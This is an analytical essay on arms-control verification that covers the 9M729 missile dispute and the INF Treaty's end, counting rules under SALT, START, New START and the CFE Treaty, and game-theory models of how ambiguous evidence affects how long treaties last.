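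The most serious accusation involved the Mk-41 launcher, part of the American missile-defence system Aegis Ashore. On warships, the Mk-41 fires both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly far beyond 500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association explained in 2014 that the Tomahawk was legal at sea, but that in Russia's view a launcher able to fire it became illegal once the United States put it on land. After the State Department's 2017 compliance report, TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported the same complaint about the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland.

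*White House Defends Against Russian Counter-Assertions of INF Violation* (Jacobson and Bradley, 2015) reported that a White House official had publicly answered all three charges. The United States said the land-based Mk-41 lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. Outsiders could not see this difference by looking at the launcher, so they had to take Washington's word for it, much as they had to take Moscow's word about the 9M729's fuel tank. Days after both sides suspended the treaty, Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launchers in Romania, and the United States replied that it was in "full compliance" (Radio Farda's *Russia Demands U.S. Destroy Missile-Defense System In Romania, Military Drones*).

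On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on land, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said this was a different system from the one in Romania. The test showed that the basic launcher could fire cruise missiles from land, as Russia had said. It did not show that the Romanian launchers could do so without modification, and no one had accused the United States of secretly deploying cruise missiles there. The American charge against Russia was more serious, because it concerned a missile already in service with the Russian army.

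### What the United States kept secret

In February 2017, Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2017) he was fairly confident that Russia had not committed "a blatant, deliberate violation". He suggested that Russia might have interpreted the treaty differently, or that its military might have paid too little attention to the law. He later accepted that the problem was probably more than a technicality, but stressed that the evidence was indirect, because nobody had reported a flight of more than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

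Podvig also questioned the secrecy. The United States had already given Russia the chassis designator, the company names and the test coordinates, so Russia would have learned nothing new if they had been published, but independent analysts could have checked whether the launcher was big enough for a long-range missile. Podvig thought the reluctance to publish encouraged people to suspect that the American case was weak.

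Coats said that Russia had kept asking for more information "in an effort to determine how the United States detected the violation". That was a good reason to withhold the evidence that both launchers had fired the same missile. The evidence may have come from intercepted radio signals or a source inside the programme, and publishing it could have ended that access. The same concern is a poor explanation for withholding the missile's name for more than three years after the public charge, when Lewis had already published it.

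No public network tracks cruise missiles over Russia the way seismic stations detect nuclear tests. The missiles fly low, and the governments best able to record their flights also have the most to lose by revealing how they do it.

### A range estimate from Russian figures

Outsiders could still test Russia's claim against its own description of the missile. In August 2025, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann did this in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, using the length Russia had given and a drawing from Russian state media. He estimated that a missile 6.73 metres long and 51.3 centimetres across had room for about 433 litres of fuel, or 407 kilograms of a dense fuel suited to cruise missiles.

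The engine used in related Russian missiles burns about 314 kilograms an hour at full thrust. Hoffmann assumed that the 9M729 needs 60 per cent of full thrust to cruise at 800 kilometres an hour, so it would burn about 188 kilograms an hour:

range = 407 kg ÷ 188 kg per hour × 800 km per hour ≈ 1,730 km

On the same assumptions, a missile with a range of 480 kilometres would need about 113 kilograms of fuel, just over a quarter of what Hoffmann thought would fit. For the range to fall below the treaty's limit, his estimates would have to be wrong by a combined factor of about 3.5.

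The weakest part of the calculation is the size of the fuel tank, which Hoffmann inferred from the missile's outline. If the 9M729's extra 53 centimetres were all fuel tank, the same assumptions would give the shorter 9M728, which the United States never called a violation, a range of about 1,300 kilometres. Hoffmann accepts that the 9M728 may have violated the treaty too, and suggests that it caused no controversy because Russia never tested it beyond 500 kilometres. His method may instead overestimate the space for fuel in both missiles. The calculation makes Russia's figure hard to believe, but it is not a substitute for inspecting the inside of the missile.

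### The missile in Ukraine

The first reports of the 9M729 in combat came on 31 October 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, told Reuters that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* cites another Ukrainian official, who counted 23 launches since 21 August and two in 2022. A military source said that a missile fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

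That missile struck a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, and killed five people, according to Ukrainian prosecutors. They repeated the 1,200-kilometre figure in a written statement in November. Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing Russia, and the press reports included no radar track that outsiders could check. But Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, according to Reuters. If the missile was a 9M729 launched from Russia, it must have exceeded the old limit even by the shortest route. A flight from Belarus could have been much shorter, but Ukraine has not alleged that the missile was launched there.

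The identification of the missile rests on wreckage. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) describes ten photographs, given to Reuters by Ukrainian law enforcement sources, of fragments from four regions of western Ukraine. Some of the fragments bore the marking "9M729". Lewis said the photographs did appear to show the missile, because the debris also resembled that of related cruise missiles. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that the debris came from the 9M729. Reuters could not verify when or where the pictures were taken, though one of its reporters saw a marked fragment in person.

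Russia has kept using the missile. One of Balmforth's sources reported at least four more launches on 17 February 2026. After a strike on Kyiv on 24 May, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express identified the same marking on debris on school grounds, according to UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile*. It added that the 9M729 is too big for the standard Iskander cruise missile launcher and has its own. The separate launcher matters to the old dispute because, under the treaty, a single launch of a forbidden missile made every launcher of the same type illegal. If Russia had used its ordinary Iskander launchers, it would have had to scrap them all to return to compliance.

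Some experts considered the matter settled in 2025. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, wrote that there was now proof and that he hoped certain colleagues would apologise for undercutting the American case. TWZ's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), which quoted him, said the missile's use was still uncertain. The photographs published since then have removed much of that doubt.

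A long flight in 2025 suggests that the missile already had the longer range before the treaty ended in August 2019. The flight does not strictly prove this, since Russia was free to enlarge the fuel tank after that date, but Russia has announced no such change, and the simpler explanation is that the missile did not need one. The flight also agrees with what Coats said in 2018, when he could not have known that Russia would later fire the missile at Ukraine.

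The timing of the attacks is another, weaker clue. After 2019 Russia declared a moratorium on deploying missiles of the formerly banned ranges, which it ended on 4 August 2025. The regular attacks with the 9M729 began 17 days later, and Podvig took this as a sign that the moratorium had been real. If so, Russia was treating the 9M729 as covered by the moratorium, although a missile with a range of 480 kilometres would have been exempt. The two launches reported in 2022 count against this reading.

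Russia had already been inconsistent on this point. In October 2020 President Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps, while insisting that the missile had never broken the treaty. He also proposed mutual inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Russia would have shown that it had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and inspectors would have visited the American launchers in Romania and Poland, but the inspections never took place.

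### Why it took so long

From 2008 to about 2011, the evidence was ambiguous. American analysts were watching tests that could have been legal, and they needed more flights to find out what the missile was for. Two Republican senators suspected that the Obama administration had kept quiet to avoid endangering the Senate's approval of New START, which came in December 2010. Gottemoeller had an interest in denying this. But Coats, who served under Trump, described the same two kinds of test, which analysts would have needed time to connect.

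Ambiguity explains less of the delay that followed. The administration briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011, but waited about a year and a half to confront Russia and more than another year to make the charge public. It may have spent some of this time on further analysis. Officials also wanted to bring Russia back into the treaty, which they thought still served American interests, and they did not see the missile as an urgent threat. Even in 2017, after Russia had begun deploying it, the incoming defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

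From July 2014 to November 2017, secrecy was the main obstacle to outsiders judging the case. The United States had concluded that Russia was in violation but would not say which missile it meant, so Russia could reply that it did not know what the Americans were talking about. NATO formally declared a breach only a year after the missile's name became public, when Trump had already announced the US withdrawal. The allies had received classified briefings since 2014, so they knew more than the public did. They probably hesitated partly because they feared what would happen if the treaty collapsed.

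Earlier disclosure might have persuaded independent experts and European voters sooner, but it might not have changed Russia's answer. On 31 October 2025, Dmitry Peskov referred questions about the missile's use in Ukraine to the defence ministry, according to TASS's *Kremlin defers question on use of short-, medium-range missiles in Ukraine*. He said Russia had refuted all the old American accusations "with very strong arguments".

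## Disputed counts under weapons ceilings, and the rules written to settle them

The dispute over the 9M729 was about how far one type of missile could fly. Under a ceiling, governments more often argue about how many weapons there are. A stock of weapons is harder to judge than an event such as an explosion. Seismologists can return to an old recording years later, but a count of missiles goes out of date as soon as a factory delivers another one, so monitors have to keep counting for as long as the limit lasts.

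They also need to know how many weapons there were at the start. Since they can rarely see everything at once, they keep a running total:

current stock = starting stock + additions − removals

Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles when a limit takes effect and hides another 50. Even if inspectors then watch every factory gate and witness every destruction without making a mistake, their total will still be 50 too low ten years later, because the hidden missiles had left the factories before the inspectors arrived.

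A small excess also looks much like an error in the count. If satellites can count missiles only to within 2 per cent, a state with 710 missiles under a limit of 700 looks the same as one with exactly 700.

### Undefined units under SALT I

Sometimes a country really does exceed a ceiling, but only temporarily. SALT I let the Soviet Union add launchers on submarines if it dismantled old ones. By 1976 it had to dismantle 51, and it was late with 41 of them. According to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), which drew on a State Department report, the Soviet side admitted the delay in the joint commission before the Americans could complain. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no new missile submarines on sea trials until then, and it kept both promises.

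Other SALT I disputes lasted longer because the agreement did not define exactly what counted. Critics pointed to 64 modern Soviet missile submarines at sea when the limit was 62. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats did not count because they had not yet been through sea trials.

The worst gap was the lack of an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile. SALT I forbade converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union refused to define "heavy". The United States announced that it would treat as heavy any missile significantly bigger than the largest light one in service. The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres.

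The two sides had agreed only that silos could not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent, without saying in which dimension. A silo's volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so if both grow by 15 per cent, the volume grows by 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15²). The State Department conceded that the SS-19 broke no provision of the agreement. The SALT II negotiators defined a heavy missile by its weight at launch and the weight it could carry.

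### Making weapons countable

Later treaties tried to settle such arguments in advance. Negotiators chose to count large objects that satellites could see, such as silos, submarines and bombers, and specified when each began to count toward the limits. Under New START, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a silo counted once workers had installed and closed its door. A submarine's launchers counted from the day the submarine first entered the water, so the parties could not argue over whether they counted during sea trials.

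Warheads are much harder to count, because they are small and sit under the missile's nose cone. START I avoided the problem by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, whatever it carried, so anyone who could count the SS-18s could multiply by ten to get their warhead total under the treaty.

New START counted the warheads actually mounted on each deployed missile, which was more accurate but required more cooperation. Twice a year each side declared its total and the number at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts had to tell them how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and checked its number.

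They could do this up to ten times a year. If a share *q* of the missiles carried undeclared warheads, and the inspectors chose at random, their chance of finding at least one such missile in a year was:

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

The chance of detection was 65 per cent if 10 per cent of the missiles carried extra warheads, but only 18 per cent if 2 per cent did. In a force of 500 missiles, 2 per cent is ten missiles, so one extra warhead on each would make an excess of ten warheads. Inspections could therefore deter large-scale cheating much better than they could catch a small excess.

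Some of the treaty's other rules made it possible to prove a breach without knowing the total. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number recorded in a shared database. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number would have had evidence of a breach even if the country was well below its limit. The treaty also listed the kinds of site where missiles not on duty could be, and limited journeys between sites to 30 days. It treated a launch canister as containing a missile from the time it left the factory until the missile was launched or removed for elimination, so inspectors did not have to open it.

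By February 2023 the two governments had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. They could check each other's figures in detail, but outsiders mostly saw totals, because the treaty forbade the governments to publish the identifiers or the coordinates of sites unless both agreed.

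### How many weapons is a bomber?

New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. The American B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, as Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, pointed out. START I had counted the same aircraft as ten. For the 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, if all were deployed, the methods give very different totals:

| Method | Warheads per aircraft | Warheads on 46 aircraft |
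|---|---|---|
| New START rule | 1 | 46 |
| START I rule | 10 | 460 |
| Maximum load | 20 | 920 |

None of these totals matches what the aircraft carry. They normally carry no nuclear weapons, because the United States keeps the missiles in storage. They could not reach 920 in a war either, because the whole force has only about 500 missiles, according to an estimate that Scappatura and Tanter cite.

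Inspectors who counted the weapons on board each bomber would usually have found none, so bombers would have added nothing to the treaty's weapons total. Negotiators also worried less about bombers than about missiles, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled. Counting each bomber as one weapon was a compromise that satellites could check, but it left hundreds of usable weapons out of the total.

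### The converted submarine tubes and bombers

New START let a country remove a launcher or bomber from the count by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons. The United States did this to four missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, 56 in all, and to 41 B-52H bombers. Pavel Podvig wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), that, as he understood it, the Navy took out the gas generators that push the missile from the tube and bolted the covers shut. On the bombers, technicians removed the switch that enables nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block a replacement and capped the wires, according to a Russian letter quoted in The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

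When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia said it could not confirm that the converted items were unable to use nuclear weapons, TASS reported. In October, TASS quoted Russia's foreign ministry on the American claim to have met the limits: "We cannot verify that." Russia also objected that the United States had left out four silos by calling them "training silos".

The objections covered 101 items. By its own count, the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers on 1 March 2023, the most the treaty allowed, so by Russia's count it had about 900. The two sides disagreed about whether the disputed tubes and aircraft still counted under the treaty, but nobody disputed where they were or what the Americans had done to them.

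Russia complained that the changes could be undone. The United States replied that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion and that Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes were still disabled. Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point, because a tube that can be restored is much like an empty launcher, and empty launchers counted. He softened this view after reading the treaty's protocol, which allowed several methods and did not require the most drastic one. He largely sided with the United States on the training silos because they could not launch a missile, though START I had counted them. Acton and Vaddi thought the United States had chosen its method for the submarines in good faith but would probably have complained if Russia had done the same.

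Russia was right that the bombers could be converted back. The US Air Force estimated that restoring about 30 of them would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each, and in December 2024 Congress authorised the restoration once New START had lapsed. But the treaty allowed reversible conversions, so this doesn't prove a breach. The Air Force had also made the converted bombers identifiable from the outside to help Russian monitors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

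The two governments came close to settling part of the dispute. The U.S. State Department reported in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) that they had reached a "mutual understanding" on extra voluntary measures for the submarine tubes. Russian inspectors could benefit from these measures only by visiting the submarines, and inspections had stopped by then.

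### The warhead limit without inspections

The two sides agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, saying that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. The United States formally found in January 2023 that Russia was not complying with the treaty, and on 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

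Russia's foreign ministry now called the American conversions a "material breach". In a statement reposted by SeaWaves, it complained that Washington had withdrawn over 100 weapons from the count. But the ministry also blamed American support for Ukraine, and *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) quotes the Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy calling the suspension "a political decision". The conversion dispute was more than five years old by then, so it was probably not the main cause.

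Russia was plainly refusing inspections and, from 28 February, sending no treaty data. The governments disagreed only about whether it had a legal excuse. It was much less clear whether Russia was still keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads, as it had promised. The Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of arms control experts, thought each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly confidently by satellite, but would become less sure about warhead numbers.

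In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. A submarine returning from long repairs with 16 missiles of four warheads each would have added 64, so Russia would have had to remove warheads elsewhere to stay within the limit.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the U.S. State Department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess that year was not militarily significant. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) was more worrying. It said that in 2024 Russia had probably been near the limit for long periods and might at times have gone slightly over it, but the department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale excess.

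It called this a "serious compliance concern", not a violation. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" only when the government has reached a finding, and "concern" when the government has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. By the same standard, Russia's refusal of inspections was a violation.

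The suspicion rested mainly on how close Russia had been to the limit and on its refusal to supply data. The unclassified report gave no count of Russian warheads for 2024, though it had a classified annex. When the United States raised the matter, Russia repeated that it would respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns. The department acknowledged that even full inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number. The question may never be answered publicly, because the law required these reports only while the treaty lasted, as NTI, a Washington research organisation, noted after the treaty expired.

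### Soviet tanks and the treaty on conventional forces

In 1990 and 1991 the Soviet Union caused a dispute over starting inventories by moving some weapons and relabelling others. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed on 19 November 1990, gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal ceilings on weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, and limited numbers of aircraft and helicopters. They had to destroy or convert equipment above the ceilings.

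Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals. This was legal because the treaty did not cover equipment that had left the area before it was signed. But the move left the Soviet Union with far less to destroy, and Western governments feared that it could bring the equipment back.

The Soviet Union also transferred three army divisions to its navy as coastal defence units. It argued that the equipment of these divisions and of its marines was exempt because the negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces. It made a similar claim for armoured vehicles guarding its nuclear missile bases. The other 21 signatories, including its Warsaw Pact allies, disagreed. The treaty counted all equipment of the listed kinds in the area, with a few stated exceptions that did not include tanks in naval units.

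The equipment was easy to identify and Moscow did not deny having it, so Western governments could concentrate on the legal argument. They also had leverage because the treaty was not yet in force. The Bush administration held the treaty back from the Senate.

The Soviet Union settled the dispute in two statements on 14 June 1991. In the first, which was legally binding, it agreed to offset the equipment in its naval units, including 933 tanks, by cutting other forces so that its total would stay within the treaty's limits. The naval units kept their tanks, and Moscow did not have to admit that it had misread the treaty. The second was a political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply.

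The Senate approved the treaty that November, and it took effect in 1992. It lasted until Russia withdrew in November 2023 and the United States suspended it a month later.

### Witnessed destruction under the INF Treaty

Washington and Moscow had much less trouble with the missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty. When they signed it in 1987, they exchanged lists of their missiles and where they were located. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to check the starting numbers. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692, while the other side's inspectors watched.

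The treaty specified how to destroy each type of missile. American crews burned the fuel of Pershing missiles and crushed the empty casings. They sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s and destroyed others by launching them. Nobody could convert a crushed casing back into a missile, so the destruction raised none of the doubts that Russia later had about bolted tubes and capped wires.

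Because the ceiling was zero, inspectors did not need a total count after the deadline, but they still had to tell banned missiles from legal ones. The first stage of the SS-20 closely resembled that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could still build, so American inspectors watched the gates of the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years.

Even here the starting inventory was incomplete. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union was destroying under the treaty, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles before the treaty took effect and left them off its lists. It argued that they belonged to its allies, which had not signed. Americans accused it of bad faith, but the missiles were few and their new owners later destroyed them.

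### The gap between counts and capability

Counting rules turn a question about military strength into one that inspectors can answer. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, the Soviet Union kept single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles in silos that looked alike. For SALT II, it agreed to count all of the roughly 180 silos as holding multiple-warhead missiles. This used up part of its allowance on weapons it did not have, but the two sides no longer needed to argue about what was in each silo.

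The count can also be too low, as it was for bombers, and governments have an incentive to build up whatever it leaves out. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries legally put more warheads on each missile. Under New START, the United States loaded one warhead on each of its 400 land-based missiles, but the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* estimated that the missiles could carry 800 in total.

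This hidden reserve is less dangerous if it takes a long time to use and the other side can see the preparations. Crews need months or years to add warheads to a large missile force, and Congress gave the Air Force until the end of 2029 to restore its bombers. Russia would have time to respond if it could watch the work, but it lost its right to inspect the aircraft when New START expired.

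## Why ambiguous evidence might shorten a treaty's life

Some breaches are much easier to deny than others, and it seems natural to expect an agreement to last longer when any breach of it would be obvious. The usual reasoning has four steps:

1. Other governments are more likely to punish a breach if the evidence is clear.
2. A government that expects punishment has less reason to cheat.
3. A government with too little reason to cheat complies.
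4. An agreement survives as long as its parties comply.

Ambiguous evidence can also end an agreement that both sides are keeping. If compliant behaviour sometimes looks like a breach, a government may withdraw even though the other side has kept to the terms.

### A repeated game

A simple game shows how the two dangers fit together. Suppose two governments have an agreement that benefits both, and each decides every year whether to comply or cheat. Cheating brings a one-off gain, *g*. Neither government can see the other's choice, only whether an alarm sounds, such as a suspicious tremor. The alarm sounds with probability *p* after cheating and *q* after compliance, and it ends the agreement for good. (These letters have different meanings from those in the formula for Bayes' rule.)

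When the agreement ends, each government loses *V*, the value of all the cooperation it would have enjoyed from the next year on. That loss lies in the future, so a government multiplies it by *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much next year matters compared with this one. An honest government already runs a risk *q* of losing the agreement, and cheating raises the risk to *p*. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

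g ≤ d × (p − q) × V

With clear evidence, the chance of an alarm is close to 1 after cheating (*p*) and close to 0 after compliance (*q*), so a government that cheats risks losing nearly everything the agreement is worth to it. If an alarm is equally likely in both cases, the right-hand side is zero. Even a severe punishment would then fail to deter cheating, because a compliant government would suffer it just as often.

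If both sides always comply, only a false alarm can end the agreement, which lasts 1/*q* years on average. With a false-alarm rate *q* of 5 per cent a year, the average is 20 years, and 40 per cent of such agreements would end within the first ten. With a rate of 0.1 per cent, the average is 1,000 years. Something else would end a real treaty before then, so once false alarms are rare, making them rarer does little to prolong an agreement.

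False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government has less to lose from an agreement that is likely to collapse anyway. If the agreement is worth one unit a year to an honest government, then *V* = 1 / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). The table uses this formula with *d* = 0.95. Its last column gives the largest gain that a government would forgo to keep the agreement, measured in years of the agreement's benefits.

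| Chance of an alarm after cheating | Chance of an alarm after compliance | Response to an alarm | Average life if both sides comply | Largest gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | End the agreement | 20 years | 8.3 |
| 90% | 0.1% | End the agreement | 1,000 years | 16.8 |
| 30% | 0.1% | End the agreement | 1,000 years | 5.6 |
| 90% | 5% | Overlook half of all alarms, otherwise end it | 40 years | 5.5 |
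| 90% | 5% | Suspend it for five years | 20 years between suspensions | 3.0 |

The monitoring system in the third row rarely flags an honest government, but it deters less than the error-prone system in the first row because it misses most governments that cheat.

Monitoring can also reduce the gain from cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report by Strait for a US government laboratory, counted this effect alongside the chance of detection. For example, an army that has to hide its missiles from inspectors can't easily train with them.

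### Forgiving an alarm

The last two rows of the table show how forgiving alarms weakens deterrence. Overlooking half of all alarms doubles the life of an agreement whose parties comply, but cuts the largest gain from cheating that it can deter by about a third. If each alarm instead suspends the agreement for five years, no alarm ends it permanently, but deterrence falls further.

Governments could instead end the agreement only after alarms in two consecutive years. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an agreement that everyone obeys would then last 420 years on average. A government that cheats every year would still bring it to an end in a little over two years. But one that cheats once, after a year without an alarm, and then complies has only a 4.5 per cent chance of doing so. Waiting for a second alarm therefore works better against a hidden stock of missiles, which is still there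 a year later, than against a single secret test. It also works only if each year's errors are independent, and those in the Semipalatinsk yield estimates were not.

Economists have studied a similar problem among firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) assumes that each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated or only that customers are buying less. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

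In the model's solution, no firm ever cheats. Weak demand causes every price war, and the firms know this, but they still have to fight each one because if they ignored low prices, each firm would find it profitable to overproduce. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5 per cent a week, so the firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then compete for ten. Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s had behaved much like this.

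A breakdown in cooperation is therefore not proof that somebody cheated. A railway can restore its old prices almost at once, but a government that has spent five years building missiles would have to destroy them to return to the agreement. Unlike the firms in the model, governments also don't know that their partners are honest, so an alarm makes them more suspicious and they may refuse to return.

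*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares ways of recovering from mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both cheat. When the game is repeated, a well-known strategy called tit for tat is to copy the other player's last move. If both players use it, one accidental breach can start a long exchange of retaliation. Generous players avoid this by letting some breaches go unpunished. Contrite players accept retaliation for their own mistakes without hitting back.

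Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to the possibility of mistakes. Contrition worked even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation, which is the risk with generosity. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, found that the most forgiving strategies generally performed best when mistakes occurred but were also easier to exploit.

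Wu and Axelrod studied players who make a wrong move by accident, not players who misread each other. Contrition suits accidental wrong moves, and the Soviet Union behaved contritely in 1976 about being late in dismantling launchers. But a government that is misread and falsely accused has nothing to admit, so it depends on the accuser's generosity.

### Clear evidence and no response

In the game, an alarm automatically has consequences. Fred Iklé, a political scientist who later headed the US arms control agency, thought real governments might do nothing. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without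 the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé developed the point in a 1961 article, which *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes at length. He expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He also thought that restoring the military situation would be a weak deterrent. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the cheat would gain if it went undetected and be no worse off if it was caught.

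Ending the agreement in the game is a restorative measure of this kind. It costs the cheat only *V*, which is very little if the cheat never valued the agreement much. An extra penalty, *F*, would change the condition to

g ≤ d × (p − q) × (V + F)

But punishing a violation also hurts the governments that do it. Iklé wrote that they must be ready for a "double sacrifice", spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. A would-be cheat may therefore doubt that they will respond. If governments respond to only a third of alarms from the clear system in the table's second row, the largest gain it can deter falls from 16.8 to about 5.7. That is less than the ambiguous system in the first row can deter when governments respond to every alarm.

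Iklé still thought the quality of the evidence mattered, because governments need public support to punish a breach. Roberts added that allies may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing the accused. Governments also have little reason to act on a breach that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

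Reluctance to punish can also make evidence seem less clear than it is. Christopher Ford, a former verification official at the US State Department, gave an example in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (2011). American law required sanctions on foreign suppliers of missile technology, and President Clinton said in 1998 that such laws put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". His administration argued for years over whether it was certain enough that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. It eventually admitted that the transfers had happened, and Clinton waived the sanctions. If governments describe evidence as doubtful because they don't want to act on it, the first step of the argument reverses cause and effect.

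### How much doubt governments accept

Even governments that are willing to respond have to decide how much evidence they need. O'Neill illustrated this choice with a curve that plots the chance of catching a cheat against the chance of accusing an honest government. The quality of the instruments determines the curve, and the government chooses a point on it.

That choice is central to Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of the disputes over nuclear test bans. In Daley's summary of her argument, technical evidence limits the plausible range of risk, and political actors decide how much risk they can tolerate. Early in 1963, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that August did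 not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

If Gallagher is right, the same ambiguous evidence may end a treaty under one government and have no effect under the next, so the values of *p* and *q* in the game depend on who is in office as well as on the instruments.

Better monitoring can make each alarm more ambiguous. O'Neill gave an example in which a new system raises the chance of an alarm when the other side cheats from 30 to 76 per cent, and lowers the chance when it complies from 20 to 10 per cent. The other side responds by cheating 12 per cent of the time instead of 53. Because cheating is now rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false, and the chance that an alarm means cheating falls from 63 to 50 per cent. An observer who saw only the disputed alarms would think the monitoring had got worse.

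Doubt can also prolong an agreement by giving a government an excuse to overlook a minor breach. A president with public proof may face pressure to retaliate, even if losing the treaty would do more harm than the breach. With weaker evidence, the president can complain privately and give the other side time to stop.

Critics of arms control such as NIPP (2026), an American research institute that favours a tougher line on violations, complain that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. NIPP concedes that this may make an agreement last longer but argues that it can damage American security. The objection is fair if the breaches are large, because a treaty that only one side keeps is not worth preserving for its own sake. It is weaker if weapons are dismantled late or a test's yield is slightly over the limit. Uncertain evidence also gives governments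 an excuse to leave, so whether it prolongs or shortens a treaty depends partly on whether they want to stay.

### When clear evidence would expose too much

Letting inspectors see more can reduce doubt, but governments often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons while another monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much about the monitored state's defences that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

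The first requirement has roughly this form:

d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ d × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. The other side is assumed to learn of a success at once. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much better off a state is with the new weapon than if it is caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the programme. Inspectors raise τ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

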